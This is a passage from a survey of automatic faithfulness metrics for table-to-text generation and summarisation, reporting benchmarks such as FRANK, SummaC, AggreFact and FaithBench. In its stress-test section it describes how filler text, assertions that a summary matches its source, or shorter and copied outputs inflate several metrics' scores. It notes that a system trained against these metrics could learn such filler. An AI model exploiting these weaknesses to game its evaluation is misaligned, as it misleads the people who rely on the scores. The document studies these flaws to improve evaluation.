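Unlike the entailment checkers for summaries, this method checks for omissions. The check assumes that a good description mentions every input fact. When the writer is supposed to choose which facts to include, as with an infobox or a basketball game, a user has to drop the check or apply it only to a list of selected facts.

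On E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions, the metric's correct/incorrect labels matched those of a script written for the dataset on 93.3% of outputs when it used eight templates that Dušek and Kasner wrote by hand for E2E. With one generic template, "The [relation] of [subject] is [value]", the match fell to 87.4%. On WebNLG, where the facts cover many subjects, the metric's accuracy against human ratings was a little over 75%. Its confidence had a Spearman correlation of about 0.63 with those ratings, compared with 0.59 for BLEU and 0.73 for METEOR, two word-matching metrics that, unlike this one, need reference texts.

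Some of the errors came from the templates. For the relation "nationality", the program had picked the template "[person] was [value]", which works for "French" but not for "United States". The model also rejected "cheap" as a description of prices under £20. The researchers reviewed 100 disagreements on each dataset and agreed with their own metric in 42 cases on one and 45 on the other.

Varied wording is a bigger problem. Among expert-labelled E2E texts, the metric's accuracy was 97.8% on one system's outputs but only 70.0% on texts written by people. A checker that does well on a system with a narrow vocabulary may therefore do worse on newer models, which write more like people.

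Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, used an NLI score to show how far BLEU can mislead. They tested LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. It described 500 tables from *ToTTo*, with only the highlighted cells as input. These are its scores as the number of worked examples in the prompt changed, together with the best BLEU of a version trained further on *ToTTo*:

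| System | Examples in the prompt | BLEU | Average probability of entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 0 | 11.3 | 0.78 |
| LLaDA | 5 | 22.0 | 0.52 |
| LLaDA with further training | 1 | 24.2 | 0.36 |

BLEU doubled while support from the table fell, probably in part because removing the other cells again left the references with facts missing from the input. In one example, the input gives only a year, a film title (*Kids in Love*) and a role (Evelyn), but the reference also includes the actress's name, Alma Jodorowsky. LLaDA wrote "Maisie Williams", and the version with further training wrote "Colin Hanks". Training on such examples would teach a model to supply a name even when the input doesn't have one.

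Merimi and colleagues did not measure how well the NLI score agrees with human judgments of single outputs, so it should be interpreted with caution. They labelled 30 outputs per model by hand, all generated with three examples in the prompt. None of the outputs from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was faithful, yet its average entailment score in the same setting was 0.30. LLaDA's average was 0.62, and 47% of its labelled outputs were faithful. The score ranked these two models correctly, but it cannot be read as the share of faithful sentences.

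### Descriptions that count, compare or add

A statement such as "3 episodes have ratings above 16%" may be true of a table in which no cell contains a 3. An extractor would find no matching record, and an NLI model given a list of single facts would have to do the counting itself. Table-entailment models, which are meant for such cases, predict whether a table supports a statement. TAPAS labels each word in the table with its row and column. TAPEX first learns to imitate a program that runs database queries.

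*FreshTab* (Onderková, Plátek and colleagues, 2025) tested TAPAS and TAPEX on statements that language models had written about Wikipedia tables. Some tables came from an older benchmark, and others dated from February to May 2025, too recent for the models to have seen in training. Crowd workers highlighted the errors that four models made on a sample of 50 tables from each set. The Pearson correlation with the workers' judgements was 0.12 for TAPAS, 0.11 for TAPEX, and 0.53 for the language model Llama 3.3 with a prompt close to the workers' instructions.

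TAPEX did better on simple statements than on those that need several steps, which are the ones that call for a table-entailment model. Its scores on the new tables were also misleading. They were lower than on the old benchmark for most models, but when the mix of topics was the same, people found fewer errors in the new set. This was partly because the models wrote simpler statements about unfamiliar tables, such as "France is in qualifying group D". TAPAS and TAPEX could not be applied directly to the study's German, French and Russian tables, so only a language model could check descriptions of them.

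### Asking questions about a table

QuestEval's models read only text, and researchers had few questions about tables to train new ones on. Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues (2021), in *Data-QuestEval*, made their own questions from datasets that pair tables with descriptions:

1. They trained a question generator on SQuAD, as for QuestEval.
2. They ran it on the descriptions. "Ana Silva was a painter from Porto" might yield "Where was Ana Silva from?", with the answer "Porto".
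3. They replaced each description with its table and kept the question and the answer.
4. They trained two T5 models on the result. One answers questions from a table, and the other writes questions about a table. Both take in the table as a single line of text.

The method works for any dataset that pairs data with text, but its training examples can include facts that are in the description and missing from the data. For example, the sentence about Dahlquist would yield the question "Which band did he drum in?" with the answer "Silkworm", although his table doesn't mention a band. Training on many such examples could teach the answering model to give an answer even when the table doesn't contain one.

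Data-QuestEval compares answers with BERTScore instead of word overlap, because tables and sentences often express the same fact in different words. If a table has "Place of birth: France" and the text says "She is a French writer", the answers "France" and "French" share no word, so word overlap would give them a score of 0.

The researchers correlated each metric with human ratings of whether a description matches the meaning of the data. For WebNLG they used 2,000 rated descriptions from ten systems, and for WikiBio the outputs of three recent systems on 200 tables. These are Pearson correlations, multiplied by 100:

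| Metric | Compares with | WebNLG | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | reference | 51.4 | 8.1 |
| BERTScore | reference | 60.8 | 8.1 |
| PARENT | reference and table | 64.0 | 9.5 |
| QuestEval | reference | 71.0 | 15.2 |
| Data-QuestEval | table | 73.5 | 18.2 |
| Data-QuestEval, trained on restaurant data | table | 71.5 | 15.8 |

On WebNLG, Data-QuestEval scores 9.5 points higher than PARENT without using a reference. Most of that gain comes from the question-based method, since ordinary QuestEval reaches 71.0 by comparing the description with the reference. Using the table instead adds only 2.5 points, but it removes the need to collect references. Training on restaurant descriptions lowers the result by only 2 points, so users with similar data may not need to train new models.

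All the metrics do badly on WikiBio. Only Data-QuestEval's correlation, 18.2, differs significantly from zero, and it accounts for about 3% of the variation in the ratings. Its lead over PARENT could be chance. WikiBio tables are larger, and the three systems were all nearly as fluent as people, so their outputs differed in subtler ways.

Data-QuestEval returns its questions and answers, so a user can see what lowered a score. One WebNLG output garbles the name of the astronomer James Craig Watson, and the metric generates the question "Where did james patson die?" The table has no answer, so the question scores 0. That score is fair for the sentence as a whole, but the question repeats an error from the output, a problem Kamoi and colleagues later found in QuestEval's questions. The score therefore doesn't reliably show which words are wrong.

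### Why PARENT looked so much better in its own tests

PARENT-W's correlation with human preferences on WikiBio averaged 0.838 at the system level, but its correlation for single descriptions in the Data-QuestEval test was 0.095. On WebNLG, the correlation for meaning was 0.887 at the system level and 0.640 for single descriptions.

Averaging can produce a gap of this size. Suppose differences between systems account for a tenth of the variation in both the human ratings and the metric's scores, and the metric tracks those differences perfectly. The other nine tenths comes from differences between individual descriptions, where the metric and the ratings are unrelated. The correlation over individual descriptions is then about 0.10. If each system's score and rating are averaged over 1,000 descriptions, the unrelated variation almost disappears and the correlation across systems rises to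 about 0.99. Dhingra and colleagues averaged over 1,100 tables.

The choice of systems also helped, because one of their two WikiBio groups mixed strong and weak systems, while the three systems in the later test were closer in quality. The earlier raters chose which text was better overall, and the later raters judged only whether the text matched the table.

### Language models as judges of table descriptions

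Since 2025 many researchers have given the table and its description to a large language model and asked for the errors. The same gap between systems and single outputs also appears here. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, used GPT-5.1 to count errors in descriptions of weather forecasts, ice hockey games, phones, charts and Wikidata entries, none of which had references. Three people checked 240 of the outputs, from four systems. GPT-5.1's scores for whole systems had a Pearson correlation above 0.90 with theirs. The people agreed with each other on incorrect facts (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81), but much less on misleading statements and statements that the data cannot confirm.

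Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, compared individual outputs from T5-large, a 2019 model that they trained on WebNLG, and Nemotron-3-Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model that they only prompted with three examples. Both models described the same 110 sets of facts. Two other language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, judged each output by answering three yes/no questions: whether the data supports every fact, whether names and values are right, and whether relations are right. The researchers also labelled the same outputs by hand.

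| Outputs from | Unfaithful by human label | DeepSeek: flagged (correctly) | DeepSeek: kappa | GLM: flagged (correctly) | GLM: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 14 | 21 (11) | 0.56 | 14 (11) | 0.75 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 9 | 6 (1) | 0.07 | 2 (0) | −0.03 |

The judges were useful on the older model but almost useless on the newer one. The raw agreement rate doesn't show this. DeepSeek agreed with the human labels on 97 of Nemotron's 110 outputs, but a judge that passed every output would have agreed on 101.

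T5-large and Nemotron make different errors. T5-large sometimes misspells a name or reverses a relation, and DeepSeek caught all ten of these errors while GLM caught eight. Nemotron's only errors were plausible additions that the data doesn't state, and the judges flagged just one of twelve such additions across both models. In the full test set, they did catch some additions that strengthen a relation, such as "plays for" where the data lists a "club", or "county seat" where it says "largest city". The trained XQDT checker was also weakest on extra facts.

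People may also label such additions inconsistently, as Song and colleagues found for claims that the data cannot confirm. Uncertain labels may therefore explain part of the disagreement with the judges. Priyanka and colleagues relied on one annotator, and a second researcher settled disputed cases with access to the judges' explanations. That procedure would tend to raise agreement with the judges, so it doesn't explain the low kappa. There were only nine unfaithful outputs, but a judge with a 50% chance of catching each one would catch one or none only about 2% of the time.

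This blind spot can distort a comparison between models. On the full test set, DeepSeek found faults in 17.5% of T5-large's outputs and 8.5% of Nemotron's, so Nemotron seems to make about half as many errors. Human annotators found faults in 14 and 9 outputs out of 110, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.36). PARENT ranks T5-large (0.693) above Nemotron (0.669), probably because T5-large was trained on WebNLG and learned the wording of its references.

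The judges were much better at finding omissions. T5-large left out at least one fact in 11 outputs. DeepSeek found 10 of these and GLM found 9, usually identifying the same missing fact as the annotator. Nemotron omitted a fact once, and both judges found the omission. For current models, a judge's coverage score is therefore easier to trust than its faithfulness score, which mostly counts outright contradictions and wrong names.

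### When the output is itself a table

Language models also produce tables, for instance from a financial report. PARENT isn't designed for this task because it scores sentences against a table. Its word matching would lower the score for "100k" where the correct table has "100,000", and would not detect two swapped columns because the words stay the same.

*TabXEval* (Pancholi, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) compares a generated table with a correct one in two stages. In the first, a program matches identical rows, columns and cells, and a language model then matches those that differ only in form, such as an abbreviated heading. In the second, the language model compares the matched cells for differences in numbers, dates, units and text. The score combines missing, extra and partly correct items, with weights that the user can set. The researchers tested it on 50 tables, each with five altered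 versions that experts ranked by quality. TabXEval's Spearman correlation with the experts' rankings was 0.44, and the next best metric, a language model that rates tables from 0 to 10, reached 0.30.

A correct table is often not available, so *TABREX* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares the generated table with the text it came from. A language model breaks the text into facts with a subject, a property and a value, and simple rules do the same for the table. The metric then matches the two sets and adds up penalties for missing facts, extra facts and wrong numbers. Users can adjust these penalties, for example by raising the one for missing facts in a hospital or the one for extra facts in a bank.

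On a larger set of 710 tables with 12 altered versions of each, TabReX had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with human rankings, against 0.63 for QuestEval, which also needs no correct table. TabXEval, which compares against a correct table, reached 0.80 in Anvekar and colleagues' own figures, although they describe TabReX's agreement with people as the highest. But TabXEval gave tied scores in 45% of cases, against 14% for TabReX. TabReX's source text was a short summary that a language model had written to match each table. A real report contains much that doesn't belong in the table, which would make missing facts harder to judge. Both benchmarks also consist of deliberate alterations, so neither result shows how well these metrics catch the mistakes that language models make on their own.

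## How the metrics agree with human judges on the same summaries

Most of the correlations and accuracies in the earlier sections come from the teams that designed the metrics, and each team chose its own summaries, labels and metrics for comparison. From 2021, several groups collected human judgements on shared sets of summaries and ran many metrics on them.

### FRANK's summaries and error types

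Pagnoni and colleagues collected summaries of 250 CNN/DailyMail articles from five systems and of 250 XSum articles from four systems, 2,250 in all. Three crowd workers judged each sentence in the context of its summary. Workers had to score over 85% on a qualifying test. The researchers also inserted sentences they had falsified themselves and blocked anyone who judged fewer than half of these correctly.

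The table lists the seven error types, with invented examples about the museum article. The last column shows the share of faulty summaries that contained each type. The shares add up to more than 100% because a summary can have several errors.

| Type | Example | Share of faulty summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong relation | Ana Reis denied on Monday that the museum will close. | 10% |
| Wrong person or thing | Ana Reis will lead the roof repairs. | 36% |
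| Wrong circumstance | The museum will reopen in May. | 13% |
| Wrong or missing reference | She said the museum will close. (No one has mentioned Reis.) | 10% |
| Wrong link between statements | The museum will reopen, and then the repairs will begin. | 3% |
| Not in the article | The repairs will cost two million euros. | 27% |
| Ungrammatical to the point of nonsense | The museum Reis roof closes said in October. | 12% |

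The workers agreed less on the type of error (kappa 0.39, even on sentences that all three had called faulty) than on whether a sentence was faulty (kappa 0.58). They were worst at spotting missing references. When two workers marked this error and the third disagreed, the third saw no error at all in 70% of cases. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that someone who has just read the article knows who "she" is and doesn't notice that the summary never names her.

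### Pooling and partial correlation

In FRANK, the workers found an error in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries. A metric that gives XSum summaries lower scores for any reason, such as their heavy rewording, will therefore correlate with the human judgements even if it does not distinguish good XSum summaries from bad ones.

Here is an invented example with four summaries from each of two systems:

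| Summary | Metric | People | Metric minus system average | People minus system average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| A3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| A4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| B1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| B2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| B3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| B4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

Over all eight summaries, the Pearson correlation between metric scores and human ratings is 0.74, but this comes entirely from the gap between the two systems. Within either system the correlation is 0, because a higher metric score goes with a better summary as often as with a worse one.

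Partial correlation removes that gap. Pagnoni and colleagues use regression to predict both the metric's score $M$ and the human score $H$ from the system and dataset that a summary came from, and then correlate what is left over. When the predictor is only a group label $g$, this amounts to subtracting each group's average:

$$\rho=\text{CORR}\left(M-\bar M_g,\ H-\bar H_g\right)$$

The last two columns of the example table have a correlation of 0. In FRANK, FEQA's scores rose with human judgement when data from all systems were pooled, but hardly rose within any single system.

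Partial correlations also leave out how well a metric ranks whole systems, so they are more useful for choosing a metric to judge single summaries than for choosing one to compare systems.

### What the FRANK test found

These are the partial Pearson correlations with the human judgements:

| Metric | All summaries | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
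| FactCC | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| DAE | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| BLEU | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| QAGS | 0.06 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| FEQA | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

BERTScore had the highest Pearson correlation with the human judgements, 0.27, which corresponds to about 7% of their variation. It is a general metric, which Pagnoni and colleagues used to compare each summary with the article instead of a reference. FactCC had the highest Spearman correlation, 0.30 against 0.24 for BERTScore precision, so the best metric depends on the coefficient. ROUGE-1 did better than both question-answering metrics although it never uses the article.

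FactCC and DAE lost most of their correlation with human judgments on XSum, where the most common error is content that isn't in the article. The rules used to create FactCC's training data never produce this kind of error. FactCC, DAE and QAGS did better on CNN/DailyMail summaries from systems without pretraining, whose errors are more like the artificial errors.

DAE was at a disadvantage in the test because its 128-token input limit cut off much of each CNN/DailyMail article. QAGS used only ten questions per summary, although its designers found in their tests that it agreed more closely with human judges when it used more questions.

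To see which errors each metric catches, Pagnoni and colleagues left out one category of error at a time and recalculated the correlations. If a metric's correlation falls when a category is left out, the metric had been catching those errors.

- FactCC was the best of all the metrics at wrong relations, people and circumstances, and it was nearly useless on wrong references and links between sentences. Its training does include pronoun swaps, but these evidently don't teach a classifier to follow a pronoun back to its owner.
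- DAE also did well on errors within a statement and was the best metric at errors between sentences.
- QAGS worked best on errors within a statement. FEQA did badly on these and caught a little invented content. Both had negative correlations for errors between sentences.
- ROUGE-L and BERTScore mostly caught invented content. Neither is much help when a summary uses the article's own words to say something false.

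Errors between sentences, such as wrong references, matter more than their overall share suggests. XSum summaries are a single sentence, so they cannot contain these errors. On CNN/DailyMail, however, a third of the faulty summaries from BART, the strongest system in FRANK, contained wrong references.

### The SummaC benchmark

Laban and colleagues combined six datasets, FRANK among them, and turned every human judgement into a yes or no. These are the balanced accuracies of three metrics on the benchmark's test data:

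| Dataset | Test summaries | Faithful by human label | FactCC | QuestEval | SummaC-Conv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 400 | 49.8% | 63.1 | 62.6 | 64.7 |
| XSumFaith | 1,250 | 10.2% | 57.6 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Polytope | 634 | 6.6% | 61.0 | 70.3 | 62.7 |
| FactCC | 503 | 85.0% | 75.9 | 66.6 | 89.5 |
| SummEval | 850 | 90.6% | 60.1 | 72.5 | 81.7 |
| FRANK | 1,575 | 33.2% | 59.4 | 82.1 | 81.6 |
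| Average | | | 62.8 | 69.4 | 74.4 |

DAE's accuracy averaged 64.2% and FEQA's 58.7%. The metrics differed much more in speed than in accuracy. On one graphics card, FactCC checked 13,900 documents a minute, SummaC-Conv 433 and QuestEval 23.

The differences between datasets in the table explain much of the disagreement between earlier papers, some of which concluded that entailment works best and others that question answering does. FactCC beats QuestEval by nine points on the FactCC sentences but loses to it by 23 on FRANK. Fabbri and colleagues add that the papers also chose different baselines and fed their entailment models different amounts of text at a time.

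Human labels caused part of the disagreement. Polytope's annotators had marked omissions and unnecessary additions as well as false statements, and the benchmark counted all of these as inconsistencies. QuestEval, whose recall half lowers the score for omissions, did best there. When Fabbri and colleagues reran the benchmark for QAFactEval, they relabelled the omissions and additions as faithful, since most of those summaries had copied their text from the article:

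| Metric | Polytope, original labels | Polytope, new labels | Average, Laban and colleagues | Average, Fabbri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 61.0 | 80.2 | 62.8 | 70.4 |
| DAE | 62.8 | 78.9 | 64.2 | 72.7 |
| QuestEval | 70.3 | 73.1 | 69.4 | 68.2 |
| SummaC-ZS | 62.0 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.7 | 76.0 | 74.4 | 74.3 |
| QAFactEval | not tested | 79.8 | not tested | 77.8 |

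QuestEval dropped from first to last of these metrics on Polytope, although it had not changed. The new labels account for only about two fifths of the rise in FactCC's average. Most of the rest comes from SummEval and FRANK, where FactCC gained 13.5 and 10.9 points on the same labels. SummaC-ZS lost almost 11 points on CoGenSumm. Single results moved by more than the gap between most of the metrics, probably because of different software versions or thresholds. QAFactEval's 3.5-point lead over SummaC-Conv is therefore a fair reason to prefer it only because both figures come from the same rerun.

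FRANK's mixture of CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries also distorts balanced accuracy. A program that passed every CNN/DailyMail summary and flagged every XSum summary, without reading any of them, would pass about 90% of the faithful summaries and flag about 63% of the unfaithful ones. Its balanced accuracy would be about 76%, well above FactCC's 59.4%. This probably explains how FEQA reached 69.9% on FRANK in Laban and colleagues' table even though its partial correlation on FRANK was zero. Anyone who tests a metric on mixed sources should report results for each source separately.

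### Newer summarisers

In 2022, *TRUE* extended this kind of test beyond summaries to other generated text. The same year, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, asked whether the metrics had kept up with the systems they were checking. They merged nine datasets into AggreFact, kept CNN/DailyMail and XSum apart, and sorted the summaries by the kind of system that wrote them. The oldest group includes pointer-generator networks from 2017, the middle group early Transformer models, and the newest group BART, PEGASUS and T5. These are balanced accuracies on CNN/DailyMail:

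| Metric | Oldest systems | Middle group | Newest systems | Newest systems, one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 67.8 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 61.0 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 64.0 |
| DAE | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 | 65.4 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 70.2 |

QAFactEval scored almost 19 points lower on summaries from the newest systems than on those from the oldest. Older systems make obvious errors, such as repeating themselves, and they produced 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries. An average over the whole set therefore mostly measures how well a metric catches mistakes that newer systems no longer make. Much of the improvement from QuestEval to QAFactEval came from catching those mistakes.

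The last column uses one threshold for all the newest summaries instead of one per dataset. This moves SummaC-Conv from first to last and QuestEval from second to first. The 95% intervals extend three to four points either way, so QuestEval's lead over QAFactEval could be due to chance. The small validation sets may also have produced poor thresholds. On the newest XSum summaries, DAE was clearly best, at 70.2% with a single threshold, probably because it had been trained on human-labelled XSum data.

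Tang and colleagues also measured how many faulty summaries each metric caught, by type of error. On CNN/DailyMail, all nine metrics they tested caught more invented noun phrases than noun phrases misused from the article. QAFactEval, for example, caught 79% of the invented phrases and 56% of the misused ones. On XSum it caught 55% of the invented phrases and 67% of the misused ones. SummaC-ZS caught 82% of the invented phrases on CNN/DailyMail but 49% on XSum. How well a metric catches one type of error in one collection therefore does not reliably predict how well it catches that type in another.

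Some of this variation may come from the annotators. When Tang and colleagues removed duplicates, they found 100 summaries that two datasets had labelled in opposite ways, and they resolved these conflicts themselves. Of the 100 summaries, 98 were in both FRANK and the XSum data from Maynez and colleagues.

### FaithBench and summaries by large language models

BART and T5 are now several generations old. *FaithBench* (2024) contains summaries by ten large language models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Its 75 articles were chosen because existing detectors often disagreed on their summaries. Annotators labeled all ten summaries of each article. Besides "consistent" and "unwanted", they could use "benign" for an unsupported statement that was true general knowledge, or "questionable" if they were unsure. The Portugal summary of the museum article would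 count as benign.

When each summary is given the most severe label that a majority of annotators chose, 396 of the 750 summaries are unwanted, 203 consistent, 84 benign and 67 questionable. The benign and questionable summaries, one in five of the total, fall into a grey area that earlier benchmarks forced into a yes-or-no label.

Detectors scored about 50% on FaithBench, the same as guessing, partly because its builders chose articles whose summaries detectors disagreed on. When two detectors give opposite verdicts on a summary, exactly one is right, so their accuracies on such summaries must average 50%. The *FaithBench* paper warns that its ranking of detectors doesn't carry over to ordinary summaries.

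Tamber and colleagues ran the same checkers on FaithBench and three other sets, leaving out the benign and questionable cases. An asterisk marks the checkers whose disagreements helped to select the FaithBench articles. The balanced accuracies are for whole summaries:

| Checker | AggreFact, newest systems | RAGTruth | TofuEval (meetings) | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large) | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
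| TrueTeacher* | 77.6 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 53.3 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open* | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted* | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |

AlignScore and Bespoke-MiniCheck were not used to select the articles and still did poorly, so the FaithBench summaries are hard in themselves. The other columns matter more to most users. AlignScore, TrueTeacher and HHEM score between 7 and 20 points lower on summaries by large language models than on summaries by BART and its contemporaries. AggreFact had found a similar drop for an earlier change of systems. Bespoke-MiniCheck and GPT-4o lose accuracy only on FaithBench. The best FaithBench result in the comparison was 68.8%, from the reasoning model o3-mini, until the same team got a better one by showing a judge human annotations of other summaries of the same article.

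### Edits that should leave the score alone

Agreement with human labels doesn't show why a metric agrees. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) trained a small classifier to predict human verdicts from surface features, such as word overlap. They called a summary hard when the classifier was confident and wrong. All six metrics tested did worse on hard summaries than on easy ones, and QuestEval and SummaC-Conv fell most sharply. Labelling errors could explain part of the drop, since mislabelled summaries are more likely to be classed as hard.

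Their more direct test changed the summaries. The researchers took unfaithful summaries that people had corrected with minimal edits. They also had GPT-4 rewrite the summaries in ways that should keep the meaning, for instance by paraphrasing or simplifying them. A good metric should give the corrected version a higher score and the harmless rewrites about the same score as before. They found several departures from this:

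- QuestEval's score did not meaningfully improve when people corrected the errors, and SummaC-Conv's did not rise either.
- Adding a random sentence from the article raised most metrics' scores as much as a real correction did, or more. The summary still contained its error. QuestEval and a prompted language model, GPT-4o-mini, were the exceptions.
- MiniCheck and UniEval, a T5 model that judges a summary by answering yes/no questions about it, often lowered their scores when a rewrite used a negative. One rewrite replaced the statement that an author "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day with the statement that the author did not realise the test was not on that day.

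The researchers then added text with no content after the summaries, either the fragment "the document discusses" or a sentence asserting that the summary matches the document. This raised the scores of SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting an error did. GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely moved. In one example, which the researchers picked for its effect, AlignScore's score for a sentence about the British release date of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76 after they added such an assertion. A system trained against one of these four metrics can therefore raise its score by learning to write filler.

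### Long documents

The benchmarks so far consist mostly of news stories or texts of similar length. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight sets of human-annotated summaries of long material, including scientific papers, government reports, short stories and groups of news articles. GPT-4o, given the whole source, reached an average balanced accuracy of 64.1%. Bespoke-MiniCheck reached 63.3% when it compared each summary sentence with each document or section separately and kept the highest score, and 59.6% with its usual method of cutting the source into fixed-length chunks.

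Two sets, from PubMed papers and short stories, inflate even these averages. They have by far the highest scores and count as much as the others, despite having only 40 summaries each. GPT-4o averages 59% on the remaining six.

Wan and colleagues also reordered the documents so that the most relevant ones came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Document order shouldn't affect the verdict on a summary, but it changed GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 7.8 points, with the largest change on a set of news articles whose original order was random. The evidence that models overlook documents in the middle is weaker. Averaged over the five datasets, accuracy was 61.7% with the relevant documents in the middle and 63.3% with them first, and on PubMed every reordering improved accuracy. The changes look more like instability than a consistent bias.

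The paper recommends scoring each document separately and taking the maximum, which loses 0.8 points on average but makes document order irrelevant. As with SummaC-ZS, this rule will reject a true sentence that combines facts from two documents.

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, repeated the rewriting test on human-written summaries of science fiction stories, rulings of the European Court of Human Rights and computer science papers. Most metrics cannot read such long sources, so for each summary sentence a program retrieved the most similar source sentences with their neighbours, and the metric's highest score on these passages counted. MiniCheck, in its 7-billion-parameter version, received the whole document. These are the average scores on the court rulings, where the metrics were least stable:

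| Version of the summary | MiniCheck | UniEval | AlignScore | SummaC-ZS | SummaC-Conv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Synonyms | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Simplified | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Paraphrased | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Shortened | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Unrelated source sentence added | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
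| Rewritten with negations | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

MiniCheck and UniEval hardly react to any change except negation. Merely rewording a summary lowers AlignScore's score by about a quarter and SummaC-Conv's by about a third, so a developer with a fixed threshold would reject faithful summaries because of their wording. Adding a sentence from the source raises the scores of AlignScore and both versions of SummaC, as it did in Ramprasad and Wallace's test.

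Scores fall most after negation, but this is the least reliable evidence in the table. An automatic check found contradictions with the original summary in 54% to 68% of the negated sentences, against about 5% or less for every other edit. Mujahid and colleagues argue that a sentence can look contradictory while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. But their printed example changes a statement that certain neural solvers learn from observations into one that they do not, and a metric should lower its score for that. Ramprasad and Wallace's rewrite about the test date keeps its meaning, so MiniCheck and UniEval probably have some trouble with negatives, though less than the table suggests.

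No one rated the long summaries for faithfulness, so this test measures stability and cannot show which metric is right. It does show that raw scores mean little on their own. The expert-written story summaries averaged 0.13 with SummaC-ZS, 0.18 with AlignScore and 0.68 with UniEval. A threshold taken from a news benchmark would reject nearly all of them with one metric and pass most of them with another. Scores also change with passage length. When the retrieved passages grew from one source sentence to five, AlignScore's average on the court rulings rose from 0.36 to 0.64, although the summaries stayed the same.

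## Coverage, length and copying: what the scores reward besides accuracy

A system can raise its faithfulness score without writing better summaries, because a faithfulness metric checks only what a summary claims. There are at least four ways to change the Reis summary of the museum article, with its one wrong name, so that even a perfect checker would find no error:

| Change | Resulting summary | Unsupported claims | Essential points covered |
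|---|---|---|---|
| none | The clock museum in Lisbon will close from May to October for roof repairs led by Ana Reis. | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| correct the name | The clock museum in Lisbon will close from May to October for roof repairs led by Tomás Leal. | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| copy a sentence | The clock museum in Lisbon will close in May for roof repairs, its director, Ana Reis, said on Monday. | 0 | 2 of 4 |
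| shorten | The clock museum will close in May. | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| say something trivial | The director of a museum in Lisbon spoke on Monday. | 0 | 0 of 4 |

Only the corrected name leaves the reader better informed about the museum's plans.

Short outputs have a further advantage when one unsupported claim makes a whole summary count as unfaithful. Suppose each claim a system makes has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others. Its summaries will be fully faithful 81% of the time if they make four claims and 54% of the time if they make twelve. A difference between two systems in their share of faithful summaries may therefore reflect only how many claims each one makes. The share of supported claims avoids this problem because it averages 95% at both lengths.

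### Metrics that follow copying

*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) tests whether trained metrics respond to copying rather than to faithfulness. A spurious correlate is a feature that correlates with human scores in the available test data but not in data built to separate the two. For example, if a test set for dialogue systems contained only professionally written replies and ungrammatical nonsense, a grammar checker would appear to measure dialogue quality very well.

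The paper measures copying in two ways. The copying rate, which the paper calls "coverage", is the percentage of a summary's words that also occur in the article. It does not measure whether the summary covers the essential points. Density is the average length of the passages that a summary copies. Neither measure distinguishes a true sentence from a false one that copies just as much.

On single summaries from SummEval's 16 systems, density correlated with human faithfulness scores about as well as DAE did and significantly better than FactCC. Both metrics also correlated more strongly with density than with the human scores. The Spearman correlations were 0.59 with density and 0.36 with the human scores for FactCC, and 0.76 with density and 0.38 with the human scores for DAE. This alone doesn't prove that the metrics rely on copying, because copied text is usually faithful, and because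 human scores contain errors that lower any correlation with them, while density is an exact count.

The ranking test is stronger evidence. The researchers checked how often each metric ranked two systems in the same order as people did, first for all pairs and then only among systems that reword the article faithfully, those with a faithfulness score above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30.

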